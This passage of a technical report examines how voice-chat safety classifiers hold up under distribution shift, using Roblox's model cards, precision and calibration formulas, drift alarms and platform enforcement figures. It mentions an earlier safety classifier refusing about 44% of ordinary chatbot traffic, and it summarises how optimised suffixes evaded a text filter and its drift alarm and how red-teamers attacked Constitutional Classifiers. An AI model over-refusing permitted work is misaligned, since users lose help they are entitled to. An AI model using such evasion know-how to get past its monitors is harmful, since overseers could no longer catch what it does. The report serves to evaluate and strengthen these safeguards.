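Noise and accents change how a sentence sounds but not whether a platform's rules allow it. When the rules change, a recording that was allowed can become a violation even though the audio is the same. A filter that recognized every word correctly would still apply the old rules. If a new policy added a category that made up a fifth of all violations, a filter that made no errors under the old policy would drop to 80% recall, even on studio recordings.

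The labels in Roblox's open-source voice filters have changed with each version. The model card for the first, released in 2024, lists profanity, dating and sexting, racism, bullying, and a category for everything else. The second version has separate labels for discrimination, harassment and sexual content, among others. The third adds labels for disruptive audio and for requests for personal information, such as asking another player for a phone number.

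Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) describes a way to keep using recordings labelled under an old policy. The network gets an extra output for the old policy, so its shared layers can learn from those recordings without affecting the output for the current policy. This preserves what the network has learned about speech, but the output for the current policy still needs examples labelled under that policy.

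As the policy grew, so did the filter. Between the first and third versions, it went from 94.6 million to 320 million parameters, from one language to 30, and from 2,374 hours of machine-labelled audio to about 280,000 hours, including 29,000 labelled by people. English recall at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 30.9% to 67.9%. Because the model size, languages and training data all changed together, the improvement cannot be attributed to size. All three versions are audio classifiers, and the first two use the WavLM architecture, so Whisper's transcription results provide little direct evidence about them.

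The cards for the second and third versions give recall by language, in both cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Language | Recall, second version | Recall, third version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| Spanish | 63.2% | 59.7% |
| German | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| French | 69.8% | 61.8% |
| Portuguese | 58.0% | 51.0% |
| Italian | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Korean | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| Japanese | 57.7% | 49.5% |

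Recall appears to have fallen in seven of eight languages, although Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a relative gain of 14% across these languages, weighted by how much people speak each one in voice chat. The two can be reconciled if the test sets or their labels changed between versions, and the cards contain evidence that they did. Recall, precision and the false-positive rate together determine what share of the test clips are harmful:

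harmful / harmless = (false-positive rate / recall) · (precision / (1 − precision))

The published figures imply that about 9% of the Portuguese clips were harmful in the second version's test and 3% in the third's. For Italian, the share fell from 11% to 6%. The table therefore cannot show whether the third version is worse in Portuguese or was only tested differently. Testing both versions on the same clips with the same labels would answer that.

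The newer card also shows that enforcement of a single policy can vary widely between languages. At the same false-positive rate, the third version catches 75.2% of abusive clips in Polish but only 29.5% in Czech, a related language. The gap may again be partly due to different test sets.

Researchers' definitions of harm differ even more than successive versions of one company's rules. Ba and colleagues count sarcasm and politically sensitive speech as toxic, but the guidelines for *MuTox* do not. When the team tested a version of ToxiAlert on DeToxy-B, an older collection with labels based only on words, it caught 80.9% of the toxic clips. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless clips) was 72.3%, so it must have flagged about 36% of the harmless clips. Some of those may have been sentences with harmless wording spoken with contempt, which ToxiAlert had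 learned to flag. Whether flagging them is an error depends on how the policy defines harm.

### The missing measurement

No one appears to have measured effective robustness for speech safety classifiers. The studies above report accuracy on several test sets or the drop from clean to noisy audio, but none fits a baseline trend.

The transfer test by Ba and colleagues comes closest to measuring effective robustness. DeToxy, an existing classifier retrained on their data, had almost the same accuracy as ToxiAlert on the home test set (85.7% against 86.3%), but a lower balanced accuracy on DeToxy-B (67.0% against 72.3%). Since the two were so close at home, this suggests that ToxiAlert has higher effective robustness. However, GPT-4o Audio scored 64.5% at home and 69.2% on DeToxy-B, so it would look extremely robust against any rising trend fitted to the other models. A simpler explanation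 is that GPT-4o Audio mainly judges words, which suits the way DeToxy-B is labelled. Unless both test sets are labelled by the same definition of harm, effective robustness combines a model's ability to handle new audio with its agreement with a new definition.

A proper study would train several dozen classifiers of varied size, both cascades and audio classifiers, on the same labelled speech. It would test them on one reference set from the same source as the training data and on several shifted sets, for example with new headsets, unfamiliar accents, recent slang or a different game. One team of annotators would listen to the audio and label every set under one written policy. The sets would also need similar proportions of profanity, bullying and other categories, because a set with more profanity would be easier for most classifiers regardless of its acoustics.

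For each classifier, the researchers would choose the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1% on the reference set and keep it fixed. They would fit the same kind of curve as for image classifiers, with recall in place of accuracy, and calculate each classifier's ρ.

Such tests would have to report the false-positive rate under shift alongside ρ, since a filter can keep its recall high by flagging almost everything. The test sets would also have to be large. With 300 harmful clips, as in the test of *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With 2,000 clips, the margin is about two points, which is small enough to detect differences like those between Whisper models.

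The researchers could then test the third premise directly by transcribing the same recordings by hand, measuring each recogniser's effective robustness in transcription, and comparing it with that of the filters built on the recogniser or its encoder. A strong correlation would justify choosing a base model by its transcription results. If the correlation were weak, or if the filters' scores varied as widely as those of the tumour classifiers on images from a new hospital, developers would have to test every filter on harmful speech from the setting where they plan to use it.

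Some of the data needed to measure effective robustness already exist. Kang and colleagues translated 1,350 clips into 16 other languages and kept the original labels, so the language changes while the policy stays the same. Fine-tuning on English examples alone raised their text classifier's F1 score on the benchmark's English speech from 0.66 to 0.86, and its average over the other 16 languages from 0.47 to 0.62. Performance improved in every language, so relative robustness was positive, but the gap between English and the rest grew. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so these results don't show whether performance outside English improved more or less than the English score predicted.

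## Safety filters in operation

A platform that uses a filter needs to know how often the filter's flags will be right and what happens to the speaker when one is wrong. The share of correct flags depends on how common harmful speech is in live traffic and on the filter's recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, while the effect on the speaker depends on the action that follows a flag. The platform cannot work out either from effective robustness, even if it measures effective robustness on the filter itself and not just on the recogniser.

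### The share of flags that are correct

Write h for the share of clips that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. A filter's precision depends on all three:

precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

In the earlier example, 1% of clips contain harmful speech, and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 288 of every 10,000 clips, and 31% of those flags are correct. Suppose that new headsets and unfamiliar accents lower the recall to 70% and raise the false-positive rate to 5%. The filter then catches 70 harmful clips and flags 495 harmless ones, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. Most of this drop comes from the higher false-positive rate, which would have reduced the share of correct flags to 15% even if recall had not changed. The fall in recall alone would have reduced it to 26%.

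Precision also depends on how common harmful clips are, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. At the original rates, 70% of flags would be correct in a game where 5% of clips are harmful, but only 4% in a game where 0.1% are. The precision on a model card therefore applies only to traffic with about as much abuse as the test set. For the second version of its voice classifier, Roblox reports a precision of 63.9%, a recall of 58.2% and a false-positive rate of 1% in English. Those figures imply that about 3% of the test clips were harmful. If 1% of live speech were harmful, the precision would be 37%. Roblox says its test sets resemble its own voice chat, so 3% may be realistic there. But other developers have downloaded the open-source model more than 70,000 times, according to Roblox (2026), and they can't assume that their players behave like Roblox's.

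### When a threshold stops working

A filter can rank clips as well as before and still fail, because its threshold was set for the old scores. In a simple model, the scores of harmless clips are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and those of harmful clips with a mean of 3.34, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.05 then gives the recall of 90% and the false-positive rate of 2% used above. If a new kind of microphone raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking does not change, but the same threshold no longer gives those rates.

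| Change in every score | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags, if 1% of clips are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.0% | 31% |
| Down by 0.75 | 71% | 0.3% | 74% |
| Up by 0.75 | 98% | 9.7% | 9% |

In all three rows, a random harmful clip scores higher than a random harmless one 99% of the time. A test that reports only this ranking score, the AUC, would show no difference between the rows. Moving the threshold by 0.75 would restore the original rates.

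The failure in the second row is harder to notice. Precision has more than doubled, so moderators who review flagged clips would think the filter had improved, and fewer users would complain about wrongful flags. But the filter misses almost three times as much abuse as before, and a platform that labels only flagged clips cannot discover this.

A uniform change in scores moves recall and the false-positive rate in the same direction. If recall falls to 70% while the false-positive rate rises to 5%, as in the earlier example, the filter has become worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart, and changing the threshold cannot restore both rates.

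Roblox deals with part of the problem by setting a separate threshold for each of the 30 languages in its *voice safety classifier v3*, chosen to give a false-positive rate of 1% in that language. This requires labelled clips in every language, and it controls only the average rate within a language. A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate for English as a whole could give 3% for one accent and 0.5% for another.

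The best measurements of safety classifiers under distribution shift come from text, not speech. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on comments from the Jigsaw collection and chose a threshold meant to catch 85% of the toxic ones. The same threshold caught only 71% of the hateful posts in DynaHate, a hate speech collection that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The published accuracy and miss rate imply that it also flagged about 63% of the harmless posts, so the classifier's scores largely failed to separate hateful posts from harmless ones.

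The researchers then updated the classifier with 800 examples from the new collection, chosen mainly because they were easy to misclassify. Recall returned to 85%, but the implied false-positive rate rose to about 71%, so much of the gain came from flagging more comments overall. On a milder shift, from earlier to later comments in the Civil Comments collection, the update raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8% while the false-positive rate stayed near 21%. Xin and colleagues conclude that choosing difficult examples works better than updating on a random balanced sample. A firm comparison isn't possible from their figures, because the random-sample results imply a different share of toxic comments in what should be the same test set.

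### Confident mistakes

A platform might hope to notice such failures from the filter's own confidence. This works only if the filter is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the clips it scores at 0.9 really are harmful. Calibration depends on how common harmful speech is:

live odds = test odds × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in the test set)

If a filter is calibrated on a test set in which half the clips are harmful, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, the odds at the same score fall to 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. This calculation assumes that harmful and harmless clips each sound the same as they did in the test set, so the filter would lose calibration even without an acoustic shift.

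Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a more severe failure, also in text. They used a language model to turn 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into vectors and trained a simple classifier on them. They then altered the test comments' vectors but kept the classifier unchanged, to simulate a company updating its language model without retraining the filter that uses it. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%, but mean confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Predictions made with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time, and 72% of the mistakes had confidence above 0.8.

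The experiment is good evidence that confidence can stay high after accuracy has collapsed, but much weaker evidence of how easily that happens. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance that broke the classifier as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about one degree. But their formula for random noise applies the setting of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions, which adds up to about 60% of the vector's length and a turn of about 31 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may change the vectors differently. The ranking collapsed along with the accuracy, so an outdated threshold does not explain the failure.

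The closest parallel in speech is a filter that adds a small classifier to a frozen Whisper encoder, as *VoiceSHIELD-Small* does. Replacing the encoder with a newer one without retraining the classifier would be reckless, however robust the newer encoder is at transcription, because two encoders can give the same sentence different vectors. When only the room noise changes, an encoder that recognises words well in noise may keep its vectors fairly stable, but the experiment gives no evidence of how stable they are.

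### Alarms that need no labels

Labels arrive slowly, so platforms would like an alarm that works from the stream of scores alone. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested several on four text classifiers. The main one compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal traffic, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

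D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a limit set using harmless traffic.

Leong simulated 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. The alarm sounded in every stream, and in 86.8% of them it sounded only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm sounded about 40 prompts after the change on average.

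This task is easier than it sounds because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones were harmless. The alarm detected a sharp rise in harmful requests, which a working filter would also have flagged. Leong states that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In voice chat, the worrying case is the reverse, in which the amount of abuse stays the same but the filter stops recognising it.

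Variation in harmless traffic also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included creative writing, code and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the limit on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Voice traffic is presumably at least as varied, since it changes with the time of day, school holidays and the release of new games.

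Small changes were hard to detect. In a simulation, about 20% of incoming prompts had to come from the new source before the alarm caught 80% of cases. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected the same proportion when only 4% of prompts came from the new source, after about 930 prompts. On the mixed traffic, however, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream, while another run of nominally the same experiment raised hardly any, and Leong could not reconcile the two. If 1% of voice clips are harmful, even a doubling of abuse would be a change well below both the 20% and 4% thresholds.

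The main alarm missed deliberate evasion in 38 of 40 runs. Leong tested it with 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes were optimised to evade one of the classifiers, and the alarm failed because that classifier scored most of them as low as harmless text. Comparing the scores of two classifiers worked better. Of 49 attacked prompts that the target classifier scored as safe, a large disagreement with a second classifier exposed 37 when Leong used one second classifier and 46 with another. A platform could compare a cascade with an audio classifier in the same way, as they have different weaknesses, but the result for text doesn't show how often this would work for speech.

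Leong also tested an automatic correction. A conformal layer outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. The set is designed to contain the right label 90% of the time, and the layer defers the case when the set contains both labels or none. After an alarm, the correction gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new data. This did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers, because the method for measuring resemblance separated the calibration examples from the new data so completely that every calibration example got the same minimum weight. On paraphrased requests, the share of cases in which Llama Guard's set contained the right label dropped from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction raised it only to 19%. For the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, the correction raised the share from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the vectors to 32 dimensions before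 measuring resemblance fixed the correction for Llama Guard and another large classifier, though Leong checked this on only one kind of shift. Speech encoders also produce vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so the same failure is likely enough that a platform should test for it.

Xin and colleagues' results suggest which alarms can work without labels. On DynaHate, where performance collapsed, the classifier's uncertainty and the share of posts it flagged both rose enough to trigger an alarm. On the later Civil Comments, none of the label-free alarms went off. The two kinds that did go off relied on people's labels. One tracked how many comments attacked a group, and the other tracked how many toxic comments the classifier missed. The change was small, since recall was still within a point of its target, but an average over all traffic conceals localised changes like this.

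An alternative is to have people listen to a random sample of all clips, flagged or not. If 1% of clips are harmful, a sample of 10,000 ten-second clips takes about 28 hours to listen to and contains around 100 harmful ones. That is enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about six percentage points, so it would detect a fall to 70% but probably not one to 85%. Sampling more heavily from clips with middling scores would make better use of the listeners' time.

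### Larger classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that scale helps a safety filter, though this evidence too comes from text. The classifiers guard Anthropic's Claude chatbot against requests for help with chemical weapons. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it. The researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data with the same settings and measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Recall rose consistently with size. It also rose with more training data and, generally, with more varied alterations of the training examples, such as translations and paraphrases.

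They also tested the classifiers on disguises absent from training. The difference in recall between familiar and new disguises was smaller for the larger input classifiers than for the smaller ones. This result is much more relevant to a voice platform than any result on word error rate, because it measures harm detection at a constant false-positive rate and only the size of the classifier varies.

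The comparison by Sharma and colleagues does not establish that size raises effective robustness, because they compared gaps without fitting a baseline trend. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also does not test the threshold, because each classifier's threshold is set separately to meet that limit.

The classifiers' false positive rate was 1.5% on harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a standard exam collection, and 26% on those from GPQA, a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at equal recall, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to limited ability, which scale can remedy. A voice filter might also wrongly flag players who act out a horror story or discuss a film about terrorism, because their harmless speech uses the vocabulary of abuse.

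Recall alone doesn't show how much ordinary traffic a filter refuses. Paid testers attacked an earlier version of the classifiers for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a general way around it, but it also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, the chatbot blocked 95% of attacks that used held-out disguises when guarded by this version, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

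The result applies best to the text classifier inside a cascade, which does the same job on a transcript. A larger model could recognise more ways of wording a threat, if the recogniser transcribed the words correctly. The inference is weaker for an audio classifier, because none of the disguises involved an accent, an echo or a cheap microphone, and a seven-second clip of bullying contains less evidence for a model to use than a detailed request about chemical synthesis. The benefit may also be uneven, as it was for the larger Qwen3Guard model, which hardly improved on romanised Hindi. Running a large classifier is also harder for a voice service than for a chatbot. Roblox (2025) reports up to 8,300 requests per second at peak for its voice classifier.

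### What platforms report

Accuracy figures for voice filters in operation come mostly from the companies that run them, and Roblox publishes the most. It evaluated every version of its voice classifier on clips that people had labelled. The third version missed 39% of violations (a recall of 61%) at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over languages and weighted by how much people speak each one on the platform.

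The way companies phrase such results can mislead. Roblox has described the second version's recall as 92% higher than the first's, which is easy to mistake for a recall of 92%. Roblox reports that recall for English rose from 30.9% to 59.1%. A false-positive rate of 1% can also obscure the number of errors. If the live filter kept to that rate and almost all speech was harmless, it would wrongly flag about 83 clips every second at the peak of 8,300 requests per second.

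Roblox claims in *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) that its system detects violations more accurately than human moderators. After the system had been in use for a year, two Roblox employees said at a conference for game developers that it had worked well but that people are sometimes better at the job, according to PC Gamer. Both statements can be true if the first is about the average clip and the second about difficult ones, but difficult clips are where decisions are most likely to need correcting.

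Public accounts don't make clear which design Roblox runs. Roblox calls its system end-to-end, which suggests an audio classifier. PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*, a trade-press article, describes speech recognition tuned to gaming language followed by classifiers, which is a cascade. Roblox may use both, or PYMNTS may have confused the live filter with the way Roblox labels its training data. How much a recogniser's robustness matters depends on which design the filter uses.

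Other reports concern behaviour in Call of Duty, a series of online shooting games that uses a voice-moderation system called ToxMod. Call of Duty (2024) reported that about 50% fewer players had been exposed to severe disruptive voice chat since the launch of one game. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) states that exposure fell by 43% and the number of repeat offenders by 67% after stricter enforcement began that June. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) states that repeat offences had dropped by more than 43% in one game and 38% in another since December 2024.

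Sanctions may well make players behave better, and these would be large improvements if they did. But if the company counts exposure and repeat offences by the filter's own detections, a filter that was getting worse would produce the same figures. If recall fell from 90% to 51%, detected abuse would fall by 43% even if players said the same things. Players might also have learned to word their insults differently, or turned voice chat off. The 2025 report adds that complaints on social media about disruptive play fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the five months before. Those complaints don't depend on the filter, but the earlier period included the launch of a new game, when more people would have been posting about the game.

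Roblox has a somewhat better measure, because its users' abuse reports don't depend on the filter's scores. Reports per hour of speech fell by more than half. Roblox also says that suspensions reduce repeat offences and user reports for up to three weeks. Neither finding shows that the right people were suspended, because someone who was wrongly flagged may also speak less, or more carefully, after a suspension.

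The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of the missing figures. All but the smallest online services must publish reports on their moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy of automated tools and their possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The act does not set a minimum accuracy, and a single accuracy figure would reveal little. The filter in the first example classifies 97.9% of clips correctly before the shift and 94.8% after it, while a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

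### What a wrong flag costs

Whether a filter is good enough depends on what the platform does with its flags. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a harmless clip and C_M the cost of ignoring a harmful one. Acting does less expected damage than ignoring the clip when the probability p that the clip is harmful satisfies

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The costs in this table are invented, with the cost of ignoring a harmful clip set to 1.

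| Action | Cost of acting on a harmless clip | Act if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the clip to a person | 1/19 | 5% |
| Blocking or muting automatically | 1 | 50% |
| Punishing the user | 19 | 95% |

Given these costs, sending every flag from the filter in the first example to human reviewers is justified both before the shift, when 31% of flags are correct, and after it, when 12% are. Muting the speaker on every flag is not justified in either condition. Muting only on the highest scores might be, provided the scores are calibrated on live speech.

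Human review makes the filter's errors less serious but doesn't remove the effect of the shift. The filter's queue grows from 288 clips to 565. If reviewers can handle only 288 and take them in no particular order, they will find about 36 of the 100 harmful clips, down from 90 before the shift. They also need to listen to the recordings, because the transcripts may contain invented text.

Automatic blocking is harder for speech than for text. A platform can check a written message before delivering it, but other players usually hear a spoken insult before any filter has finished processing it. In practice, blocking therefore means muting what the speaker says next, and a false positive silences a player mid-game. A brief warning is less disruptive, and Roblox starts with one before moving on to harsher penalties.

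Sanctions carry over from one session to the next. Call of Duty mutes offenders in both voice and text chat across the game, and on Roblox repeated violations can end in the loss of voice chat. Requiring several flags before punishing a user protects people unequally. Suppose a platform punishes anyone who gets three flags in 20 clips, and a player says nothing harmful in any of them. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 2% gives that player a 0.7% chance of punishment. At 5% the chance is 7.5%, and at 10% it is 32%. A fivefold difference in the error rate therefore produces a 45-fold difference in the chance of punishment. The filter's errors on one player's clips are also unlikely to be independent, because the accent or microphone that caused the first error will still be present in later clips.

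In the Whisper model card, OpenAI recommends that developers test the model thoroughly in their particular setting before deploying it. It advises against using Whisper in high-risk decision-making, where errors can have serious consequences, and says that it has not evaluated the model for classification and does not consider that use appropriate. A cascade that sends transcripts to a reviewer is close to the intended use. An audio classifier built on the encoder is a different model and needs its own tests. A system that suspends users based on unreviewed transcripts is the kind of decision-making OpenAI advises against.
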